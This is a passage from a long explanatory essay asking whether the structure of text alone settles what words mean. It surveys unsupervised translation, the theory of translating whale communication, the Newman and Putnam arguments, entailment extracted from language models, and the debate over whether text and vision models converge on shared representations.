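This is less surprising for two models of English than it would be for English and Finnish. Both models learn from text in which people use the same words, make the same distinctions and write about many of the same things. Two languages can make different distinctions, as English does with *sheep* and *mutton*, and their speakers may write about different subjects. Jha and colleagues also assume that the user knows the language of the hidden passages. In one respect, though, passages are harder to match than words, because a language has a limited vocabulary but no fixed list of possible passages.

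*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) falls between these two cases. It compared language models trained separately, each on a single language. A rotation could bring their representations of translated sentences close together, and the fit improved with larger models, more data and more closely related languages. The same rotation could transfer factual content from one model to another. But the researchers calculated the rotation from sentences they already knew were translations. The experiment therefore showed that a good match existed, but didn't test whether it could be found without those sentences.

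## When does structure alone settle what symbols stand for?

The program in the previous section could match four English words with four unread ones because their directions were unevenly spaced. The same principle applies to relations between words. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, illustrate it with sentences like these about what eats what:

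| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | *bwytaodd siarc siarc* |
| salmon eat herring | *bwytaodd eog bennog* |
| sharks eat sharks | *bwytaodd siarc eog* |
| herring eat shrimp | |

A reader who knows no Welsh can guess that *bwytaodd* means "eat", because it appears in every sentence. That leaves three Welsh words to match with four animals, which can be done in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. In the English list, only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* must be "shark". Sharks eat just one other animal, so *eog* is "salmon", and *bennog* is then "herring". The sentences also show the Welsh word order. If the animal being eaten came first, *eog* would have to be another animal that eats sharks, and the English list has none.

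Suppose the English sentences are "owls eat mice", "owls eat voles", "mice eat seeds" and "voles eat seeds", and four sentences in an undeciphered language express the same facts. A reader can find the words for owls and seeds, but either of the remaining two nouns could mean mice or voles, because swapping mice and voles leaves every relation unchanged. Such a swap or rearrangement is called a symmetry. The Etruscan words for "four" and "six" are hard to tell apart for a similar reason.

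A mapping is identifiable if the data leave only one candidate. It can fail to be identifiable because the reader has too little text, or because more text of the same kind wouldn't help. Without the sentence *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, the three Welsh animals could also be salmon, herring and shrimp, and adding that sentence would solve the problem. But more sentences about owls, mice, voles and seeds would only repeat the same facts. To tell the words for mouse and vole apart, the reader needs a different kind of fact, such as that mice often live in people's houses and voles seldom do, or an anchor for one of the words.

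Real languages may have few perfect symmetries. *Left* and *right*, for example, are used in very similar ways, but many texts mention that most people write with their right hand, which helps distinguish them. Near-symmetries, such as the one between tigers and crocodiles that probably misled Google's system, are more of a problem.

### A theory for translating whales

Goldwasser and her three co-authors work with Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate. They define a correct translation as one that would agree with a mermaid fluent in English and whale. Where English has no suitable words, the mermaid might write "something about echolocation".

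Most methods in the previous section needed texts on similar subjects in both languages. English texts cover subjects that whales don't discuss, such as smartphones, so the researchers make a weaker assumption, that they can score how plausible an English text would be as a translation from whale. A language model could help with this. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The researchers then choose the translator that produces the most plausible English overall.

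Their first mathematical model is a web like the one above, except that chance decides which animals eat which. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is no more than a constant times

log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

- *n* is the number of animals in the English web, and *r* is how many of them the unknown language has words for.
- *α* is the common ground between the two webs. At 1 they agree on every fact about the animals they share, and at 0 they agree only by chance.
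- *d* measures complexity. It is the average number of animals that each animal eats, counting only animals with a word in the unknown language.
- *m* is the number of sentences the reader has in the unknown language.

The second term comes from having only a sample of the language, and four times as many sentences would halve it. The first term doesn't contain *m*, so more sentences don't reduce it. Even a reader who had seen every fact the unknown language can express would know only a limited number about each animal, and these might fit a wrong animal just as well as the right one. For instance, both webs might contain several triangles in which each animal eats the next.

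A more complex language gives the reader more chances to notice a mistake. Suppose a tenth of all possible "eats" facts are true in each web, and *α* is 0.2. Each true fact about an animal has a 28% chance of being true in the English web too if the reader has translated the animal correctly (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and a 10% chance if not. With five facts, a correct translation has 1.4 matches on average and a wrong one has 0.5, so a wrong one could easily get more matches by chance. With 200 facts, the averages are 56 and 20, and a mix-up is very unlikely, which is why richer languages need less common ground. The *α*² in the formula means that halving the common ground requires four times as many facts per animal.

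The guarantee is weak. With the constants from the full theorem, two webs of a million words that agreed completely would need about 9,000 facts per word to guarantee an error below 10%, even with unlimited text. The formula is more useful for showing how the quantities trade off.

The researchers tested this on random webs with ten animals in English and nine in the other language. That allows about 3.6 million translators, few enough for a computer to try them all. As the theory predicts, translation was more accurate with more common ground and with more animals in the unknown language. But the theorem shows only that the best-scoring translator will be accurate, and finding that translator could take far too long with a realistic vocabulary.

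### Shared nonsense

The second model assumes only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, and nothing about words or grammar. For example, "I died 3 times tomorrow" would presumably be nonsense in a whale language too. A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible whale text into English nonsense, and the reader can then reject that translator.

Suppose a fifth of all texts are nonsense, and a translator gets 10% of whale texts wrong. Each text then has a 2% chance of being translated into nonsense, so the chance that the translator gets through 1,000 texts without producing any is less than two in a billion. If there were a million such translators, probably none would get through, but if there were a trillion, about 1,700 would. The amount of text needed to rule out wrong translators therefore grows with the number of bits it takes to describe a translator, much as the unicity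 distance of a cipher grows with the uncertainty about its key.

Both models leave out most of what makes symmetry a problem. The first uses large random webs, which almost never have symmetries unless they contain very few facts. The second makes sentences nonsense at random, so no wrong translator can consistently avoid producing nonsense. In a real language, a translator that always swapped the words for two similar animals would produce very little nonsense. The theorems therefore show that translation without matched texts is possible in principle, but they don't show that whale communication, or any human language, is irregular enough for it to work.

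### Checking a translation that nobody can read

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that millions of fluent, mutually consistent translations would be a good sign that a whale translator worked. They illustrate this with a short passage in which a speaker who has just come back from the reef says there were many sea turtles there. GPT-3 gave the passage a probability of about 10⁻²². The probability fell to 10⁻²⁶ for a similar passage that began with "ocean basin" and then switched to "reef". Using "basin" throughout gave 10⁻²⁵, still a thousand times less likely than the original. The researchers suggest that this is because turtles don't live deep in an ocean basin.

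A single mistake is therefore hard to hide, because the translator would have to change the turtles too, and then whatever else the whales said about them. But a translator that changed everything consistently would pass the test. The researchers mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Philosophers have argued that mistakes of this kind are always possible if we have only structure to go on.

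### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our perceptions. A year later, the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would mean we know almost nothing about it.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains structure with a map of who knows whom. Draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The dots and lines have the same structure as the group of people, though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like friendship. The objection then has four steps:

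1. If we know only the world's structure, all we can say is that some relation between its objects has that structure.
2. In logic, a relation can be any list of pairs, however arbitrary.
3. Given the right number of objects, it is always possible to write a list of pairs with the required structure.
4. So the claim tells us nothing about the world except how many objects it contains.

For example, if we number any four cups 1 to 4, the pairs 1–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 have the same structure as the English food web with sharks, salmon, herring and shrimp. So some relation between the cups has the structure of the food web, but this would be true of any four things.

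Newman argues that it doesn't help to rule out relations that are merely lists of pairs, because objects usually have real but trivial relations that would do just as well, such as having names from different alphabets. Requiring the relations to be important doesn't help either, because if we know only which objects they connect, we can't tell which relations are important. Newman concludes that we must know at least one relation directly. He suggests the relation between events that are next to each other in space and time, which we know from experience.

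### Putnam's cats and cherries

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language half a century later. Newman had anticipated it, according to *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984). In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam argued against the view that a scientific theory could fit every possible observation and still be false. He thought that a consistent theory could always be made true by reinterpreting its words.

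Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe his best-known example. It starts with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Putnam invents two new words, here written CAT and MAT, whose reference depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | CAT refers to | MAT refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
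| No cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks |

In the first case, "A CAT is on a MAT" means that a cherry is on a tree, which is true. In the second, it has its ordinary meaning and is also true. In the third, it means that one subatomic particle is on another, which is false. The new sentence is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. Putnam showed how to reinterpret a whole language in this way. So even if we knew whether each sentence would be true in every possible situation, we couldn't tell from this whether a speaker's word referred to cats or to CATS.

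The obvious answer is that people learned the word *cat* from encounters with cats, and not with cherries. Putnam replied that this causal theory of reference is just another set of sentences, whose words can also be reinterpreted. David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought this missed the point. He argued that if a causal link fixes what *cat* refers to, it does so by existing, so reference has to fit the link itself, however anyone interprets a description of it. Similarly, a lock limits which keys will open it, whatever is written on their labels.

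Lewis preferred another constraint, though. He thought that some things and classes are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. Silver things are a natural class, green things less so, and most possible classes are jumbles. We can refer to a jumble. Lewis's example is an object made up of his coffee, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. But we need a special reason to interpret a word as referring to a jumble. He accepted that some uncertainty about reference would remain.

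This is a good reason to reject CATS, but it doesn't help with the mice and voles, which are equally natural. It is also a theory of what makes a word refer to something, not of how a learner could find out what the word refers to. A learner who expected words to stand for natural classes could use it, but that expectation would have to come from somewhere other than the order of the symbols.

### Why translation is still possible

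Neither argument shows that the Welsh puzzle is unsolvable. Newman chose a new relation between the cups to suit the structure. The Welsh reader can't do this, because the English sentences already fix which animals eat which, so 23 of the 24 possible pairings are wrong.

Putnam's argument doesn't undermine the translation either. If *shark* referred to a strange collection of cherries and quarks, *siarc* could refer to the same collection and would still be the right translation. A reader can therefore match two descriptions of the world without settling what either is about.

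Lutz (2017) makes a related distinction in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* If Russell meant only that some suitable relation exists, we know only how many objects there are, as Newman said. But if we know the structure of particular relations, we know a great deal, though still not which objects they hold between.

This gap hardly matters to someone translating Welsh into English, because English is already connected to the world, but it matters more when neither language is. The next section describes a theorem about rotations between text and image models, where one structure comes from pictures instead of words.

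### What statements of equality reveal

The eating web consists of facts stated in plain sentences. Real texts also contain indirect clues about meaning, and some are easiest to see in computer programs. Programmers often include tests such as `assert x == 3`, which stops the program if *x* isn't 3. They usually expect these tests to pass, so a reader with enough code could learn which expressions have equal values.

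*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues. The learner can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context, and must work out without error which expressions are equal in every context.

Structure alone can settle what symbols stand for if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it appears. Ordinary arithmetic is one example. To classify "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value, then uses that string's position as a label. "3+1" gets the same label, so the learner can identify the two as equal without learning what four is.

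The second result concerns programs that compare a number *n* with a hidden number *M*. The learner knows that *M* could be any whole number or infinity. Suppose it asks whether *n* is less than *M* for values of *n* up to a billion, and the answer is always yes. *M* could be infinite or a billion and one. However many times the answer is yes, the learner can't rule out a larger finite value, so it can't be sure it will get every future comparison right.

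This impossibility result is valid, but it limits learning from text less than it seems to. Someone who could run the program but not look up *M* would have the same problem. The result also depends on allowing *M* to be infinite and on requiring perfection. If *M* were known to be at most a million, the learner could find it with about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

Natural languages aren't strongly transparent, since words like *I*, *today* and *that* refer to different things in different situations. The first result therefore doesn't apply to them. The researchers expect something like the second to hold for natural language, but don't claim to have proved it. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested language models on an artificial language of logic. When the language was strongly transparent, the models learned from the expressions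 alone to compare their values. They did substantially worse when the researchers removed only the transparency.

### Which sentences follow from which

A later theorem was more encouraging about what text contains. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that the probabilities of texts alone are enough to work out which sentences entail which, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote the texts.

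In the simplest version, speakers choose at random from all the sentences they believe. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is then as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who has two cats has a cat. They are less likely to add "I have a dog", because only some people with two cats also have a dog. So sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), where *p* is the probability of a text.

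Real speakers don't choose sentences at random. The main theorem assumes that they try to be informative without wasting words, a principle associated with the philosopher Paul Grice. Such speakers rarely state what they have already implied. In this case, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end)

Each side compares the probability of adding *y* with the probability of stopping. If the two sides are equal, saying *y* after *x* is just as pointless as saying *y* twice.

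The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. The researchers calculate that estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but there is little reason to expect accurate estimates for texts that almost nobody writes, such as the same sentence twice. In an artificial language with three possible situations and seven basic statements, a simple model did separate entailed from unentailed pairs better than chance.

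They also prove, more generally, that any relation between meanings can in principle be recovered from an ideal language model if every two possible sets of meanings would give at least one text different probabilities. This is the identifiability condition again. The proof doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation or show that English meets the condition.

### The test ran backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using human-labelled sentence pairs. The scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance on the general datasets, and models that predicted text better tended to have more accurate scores. These models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

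But the test usually worked better with its prediction reversed. According to the theory, speakers should avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, yet the models usually gave such sentences a higher probability. The original prediction worked better only in some cases, such as sentences with *and* and *or*.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. The researchers found that the share of sentences entailed by the five before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They reason that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than 0.005%. Some writers were repeating a point for emphasis, like the Yelp reviewer who complained about a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summing up or drawing a conclusion. The researchers suggest that the test could reverse because an explanation makes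 its conclusion easier to say and understand, but they can't fully explain why it reverses in some cases and not others.

So the probabilities contained information about entailment, but the theory gave the wrong way to interpret it. The researchers discovered the error using pairs that people had already labelled. The program that swapped the labels for vowels and consonants in *Don Quixote* had a similar problem.

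Even a perfect test of entailment would recover conceptual role but not reference, because Putnam's reinterpretations preserve every entailment. It could still help with translation. A web of entailments contains far more kinds of fact than a web of what eats what, so it should have fewer symmetries and be easier to match with that of another language.

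## How few examples connect text to the perceived world?

Researchers can also match a language with pictures. A vision model turns photographs into embeddings, just as a language model does with text, so researchers can compare how the two models arrange their embeddings for cats, dogs and boats. If the arrangements are similar enough, a few captioned photographs might be enough to match the remaining words and photographs.

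### Colours and directions

Early tests used small domains such as colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou and colleagues, 2021) compared text-only models' embeddings of colour words with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The embeddings matched the colour space better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

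Even if colour words and perceived colours have similar arrangements, that doesn't determine which word goes with which colour. Suppose a reader knew only that six colour words form an evenly spaced circle. The circle would fit the visible colours in 12 ways, because it could start at any of the six and run in either direction. Examples showing which words mean red and orange would leave only one.

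In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples in a prompt, such as numerical colour codes with their names, or a grid of digits that showed what "left" meant. The smaller models struggled, but the largest GPT-3 model could also handle some words it had no example of, such as "right". To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also rotated the whole grid or colour space. These models are now old, and the test represented the world only as text.

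### Neighbours in photographs and captions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extended the question to photographs of all kinds. They argued that AI models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's ideal reality. As part of their evidence, they found that larger vision and language models matched more closely in which things they represented as similar.

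They measured this by mutual nearest neighbours. For each of *n* captioned photographs, the vision model's embeddings give the *k* most similar other photographs, and the language model's embeddings give the *k* most similar other captions. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

(1/*n*) Σ |image neighbours of *i* ∩ caption neighbours of *i*| / *k*

Here is an invented example with six photographs. Each cell lists the nearest neighbour first.

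| Photograph | Nearest images | Nearest captions |
|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf |
| bus | truck, ferry | ferry, truck |
| truck | bus, ferry | bus, ferry |
| ferry | truck, bus | bus, truck |

With *k* = 1, the models agree about the wolf, the cat and the truck, so the score is 0.5. Unrelated models would average 0.2. With *k* = 2, the score is a perfect 1, but any two models that separate animals from vehicles would score the same.

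### How detailed is the agreement?

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and *k* = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this test measured only broad categories, as *k* = 2 does in the table. They compared a language model with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and got a score of 0.135. When they looked for neighbours among 15 million images instead, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of at least 0.35 in similar tests.

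With more photographs to choose from, each model finds neighbours that are closer by its own measure of similarity. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues raised *k* in proportion to the number of images, the score stayed stable, so the models do agree at a broad level.

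The researchers used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, but agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how the models ranked all the distances between images and between captions, vision and language models agreed only 51% to 58% as well as two good vision models did. Most of the agreement lay in the three directions along which the embeddings varied most.

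Another problem, raised in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), is that some measures give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models have longer embeddings, which leave more room for chance similarities. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

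To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions and recalculated the whole score, including the choice of layers. If *τ* is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*

For example, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.125 if *τ* is 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and CKA, a measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They say this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

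Koepke and colleagues reply that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is mostly agreement about categories, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that calibrated agreement also extends to how neighbourhoods connect with one another, but that agreement about distances was much weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the two sides have used measures of different strength with different settings, and considers overall convergence an open question.

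The quality of the captions matters too. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reported that the trend returned when captions described the images well. The correlation between a language model's knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 on detailed human-written captions and 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length.

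The best score was 0.143 on the Wikipedia images and above 0.3 on two sets with better captions, while models of the same kind of data reached about 0.5. All these scores used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so they don't resolve the objection about detail. Text and images share the broad arrangement, but researchers who match them will probably confuse similar things, as the Google system did with tigers and crocodiles.

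### A theorem about rotations

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which a text model and an image model must learn the same arrangement. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains on pairs of related inputs. Training brings the two embeddings in each pair together, while another rule stops all the embeddings from collapsing to the same point. The argument for the theorem is short:

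1. The world has a finite number of states. Each photograph or caption shows one of them, and no two states look or read the same.
2. The text model trains on pairs of captions and the image model on pairs of photographs. Both sets of pairs combine the same states equally often.
3. Training depends only on which inputs go together and how often. If we replace every photograph and caption with the state it shows, the two training problems become identical.
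4. Identical problems have the same solutions. Rotating all of a model's embeddings makes no difference to its training goal, so the two models can still differ by a rotation.

The theorem also assumes that training is perfect, that data is unlimited, and that the best solutions differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The researchers prove that the last assumption holds for one type of JEPA, but not for the type they used in their experiments.

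The first assumption is clearly false of ordinary captions, which leave out most of what is in a photograph. The second already contains much of the conclusion, because it requires the relations between states to be the same in both kinds of data. If they differ, another theorem limits how far apart the two arrangements can be. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions. The theorem explains why a good match could exist, but doesn't guarantee one between real models.

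### Finding the rotation

Even if the theorem applies, someone still has to find the right rotation. The simplest statistics of the two sets of embeddings can't help. In the theorem's main case, training gives the embeddings an average of zero and the same spread in every direction, and rotating them changes neither property.

For example, if four embeddings sit at the corners of a square centred on zero, turning the square by 45° doesn't change their horizontal or vertical variance. The turn can still be detected from the positions of the corners, which is why matching without pairs is sometimes possible. But a 90° turn can't be detected, because it moves each corner to where another one was. Evenly spaced words couldn't be matched between two languages for the same reason.

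Matched pairs of captions and photographs show directly how to align the two. In two dimensions, suppose the caption "cat" lies at 0° and a photograph of a cat at 72°. Either a 72° rotation or a reflection could align this pair. If the caption "dog" lies at 20°, its photograph should be at 92° under the rotation and at 52° under the reflection, so one photograph of a dog shows which is correct.

In *k* dimensions, *k* pairs are enough to determine the rotation, provided their embeddings don't all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. A rotation is linear, so once we know where it sends *k* independent directions, we know where it sends everything else. The Procrustes step from unsupervised translation calculates the rotation from the pairs.

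Real models match only approximately, so more pairs help average out the errors. One of Balestriero and LeCun's text models had embeddings of 384 numbers. With a map fitted on about 1,000 pairs, it picked the right caption out of 1,000 for 24.6% of test images, and with 30,000 pairs this rose to 34.6%.

### Why next-token prediction is inefficient

"A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" could describe the same photograph, though they have few words in common. A JEPA trained on such pairs learns to ignore the wording and represent the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call these paired captions good views. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden are bad views, because they share wording as well as meaning.

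The researchers show that next-token prediction has a similar form to a JEPA, with the start of a text and its continuation as the pair. The two parts share an author, style and word choice as well as a subject. Training can bring the model's representations of the two beach captions together when similar words follow both, but this takes a lot of text. The theorem doesn't strictly cover next-token prediction, so they treated this explanation as a prediction to test.

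They trained three small text models on texts from 940 million web images, without using the images themselves, and compared the three with existing models. The table gives each model's mutual nearest neighbour score with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, a language model | 72 billion | 0.154 |
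| Llama 3, a language model | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction on the JEPA's texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views | 109 million | 0.088 |

In another run, the good-view JEPA reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111, or about 42 times as many.

The score of 0.184 is the average of three runs. A fourth run with a different setting scored 0.121, but the average of all four was still higher than the large language models' scores. A bigger problem is that two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning program that had the image as input. In a smaller experiment without a captioner, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The captions therefore give the small model an advantage over Qwen and Llama that has little to do with its training method. The comparison among the three small models is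 fairer because they used the same texts, but only the good-view JEPA's training used information about which texts belonged to the same image.

Language models trained by next-token prediction can share a good deal of structure with vision models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared a text-only Llama model with one that also accepts images. In each model, they found the direction that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps the text-only model's directions onto those of the second model. They then added the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog", two words not used for fitting, to the second model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

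The second model had learned from images with text, so the researchers also tested image classifiers trained without text. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 category names, and the language model's direction for a new category then raised that category's score above almost all the others. However, the classifiers had still learned human categories from photographs that people had labelled.

### Matching without any pairs

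In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to find the match from the two arrangements alone, for a small number of categories. Their program looked for the assignment of words to groups of images that best preserved the similarities within each set. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which soon becomes hard to solve as categories are added. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million assignments, and thirty allow about 10³². According to *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), methods of this kind worked with at most a few hundred items.

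In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) adapted the clustering method of mini-vec2vec to images and text. As in the original, the program matches clusters, uses them to make a rough list of pairs, and then calculates and refines a rotation from that list.

They tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on photographs and captions from the same collection, without giving the program any matched pairs. On average, 15.4% of the candidates ended up closer to an item than its true match did. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs, gives 0.06%. When the captions came from a different collection, the average rose to 23.6%, still below 50%, so the method doesn't depend on hidden pairs.

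Schnaus and colleagues also used the match to produce images from captions. The images usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked the details, as one would expect if text and image models share only a broad arrangement.

Balestriero and LeCun applied the same method to their own text models. The table's second column gives the average share of candidates that were closer than the true match. The third gives the accuracy of sorting images into ten categories.

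| Text model matched with DINOv2 | Closer than the true match | Ten-category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA, 109 million parameters | 1.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1.8% | 83.4% |
| Bad-view JEPA, 109 million parameters | 2.6% | 78.1% |
| Next-token prediction, 109 million parameters | 28.7% | 25.5% |

The small next-token model failed in half its runs, but Qwen3, a much larger language model, did about as well as the best JEPA on these measures. Next-token prediction may therefore be an inefficient way to learn this structure, but a large enough model can learn much of it.

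The method is less reliable with less data. On a smaller collection, with about 15,000 photographs and the captions of 15,000 others, the good-view JEPA picked the right caption out of 1,000 for 16.4% of images on average. None of the other text models got above 0.3%. Results varied widely between runs, but choosing the run that best fitted the unmatched data worked well for the good-view JEPAs. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) proposes using collections of models to make the matching more reliable.

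There is still no dependable way to tell from unmatched data whether two arrangements are similar enough to match. Schnaus and colleagues could predict success from CKA, but calculating it requires matched pairs. A decipherer who compares an unread language with a possible relative has much the same problem.

### Twenty pairs, or ten

A few pairs improve the match considerably. With up to 20 pairs, Schnaus and colleagues' method had errors at least 14 times smaller than those of the best competing method given the same pairs. Six of the seven competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to do as well as it did with none, and the seventh never did. For this photograph collection, the shared arrangement was therefore about as useful as a few hundred captions.

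Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tried using ten pairs, each a simulation matched with its description, on material that vision models rarely see, such as simulations of fluids. Their method, Platonic Reasoning, starts with a model trained only on simulations and a text model trained only on descriptions of them, then uses the ten pairs to fit a map between the two. For a new simulation, the program finds the five nearest descriptions and gives them to a language model along with a question. One question is how the pattern would change if the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heat drives the flow, were ten times smaller.

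The answers scored 66.2 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for a vision-language model fine-tuned on the same ten pairs. The score fell to 36.4 with random descriptions, so the language model wasn't just relying on general knowledge of physics. Vision-language models still scored higher on photographs, which they already handle well.

The figure of ten excludes a few hundred other pairs, which the researchers used to choose how to train the text model and to set up the program, but not to train any model. They also had plenty of unmatched text about each subject.

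Ten pairs are enough for a coarse match, probably because most of the dimensions matter little for it, although the theorem calls for as many pairs as there are dimensions. A rotation in 384 dimensions has 73,536 independent angles, but a rotation among ten directions has only 45. In an earlier test of the researchers' caption model, the best rotation gave a correlation of 0.70 between text and images along the main direction of the text embeddings, but only about 0.1 by the sixtieth. A few examples can fix the main directions and identify the kind of simulation, but they can't determine finer distinctions that depend on the other dimensions.

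### Text by people who can see

All of these experiments depend on what people chose to write. Caption writers name the objects in a photograph, describe what they are doing and often mention their colour. They have already put the visual scene into words, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on captions groups scenes by how they look.

Balestriero and LeCun reduced this advantage by training on sentences from Wikipedia, after removing any that matched the test captions. For each sentence, a text-only language model wrote two descriptions of an imagined photograph, which served as good views. A text model with 109 million parameters trained on these descriptions scored 0.188 against a larger version of DINOv2. The best of 30 language models with up to 284 billion parameters scored 0.169. The researchers had used captioned photographs to choose the instruction to "imagine", but the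 training texts did not come from images.

The imagined details show that the language model got its visual information from people who had seen what they wrote about. In a related test with real captions, one photograph shows a woman in front of a wall with graffiti, which its caption doesn't mention. The model, which had never seen a tennis court, instead described her on a typical one, with a yellow shirt in one description and an orange outfit in the other.

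So these results don't show that every author's text would match photographs. The aliens imagined earlier might perceive their surroundings by echo and have little to say about colour. This limitation matters less for existing language models, because people who can see wrote most of the text they learned from. The photographs also reflect human interests, since people decided what to photograph.

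### Captions and place names

Ventris used Amnisos and Knossos much as these researchers use captioned photographs. Because of his grid, he also learned from each name about signs it didn't contain. Similarly, a matched photograph and caption help place images and words that have no match.

Ventris's problem was easier than matching text with images. He only had to match the rows and columns of his grid with sounds, and a correct name settled several signs exactly, so two names and a few signs from Cyprus were enough for him to start reading Linear B. Matching text with images precisely requires estimating thousands of angles from noisier pairs of embeddings, so the match still improves after thousands of pairs.

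No one gave Ventris a matched pair. He had to guess that the tablets mentioned the Cretan town of Amnisos and find a word that fitted. His work was closer to matching without pairs, except that he knew from Greek writers what the towns of Crete were called. When a second name fitted signs he had already placed, he had good evidence that the first guess was right. Someone matching two sets of embeddings could run a similar check by holding out a few captioned photographs.

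## Do language models ground their concepts?

Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about, beyond their relations to other symbols. Text and vision models can arrange their embeddings in similar ways without either model's symbols being about anything. Researchers still disagree over whether language models have grounding, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided".

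Some of the disagreement is about what "meaning" means. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations have no meaning. They may still carry what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, which differs between "the morning star" and "the evening star" although both phrases refer to Venus. The rest of the disagreement is about what a learner could find out from text alone, and the decipherments are useful evidence on that question.

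### Harnad's dictionary

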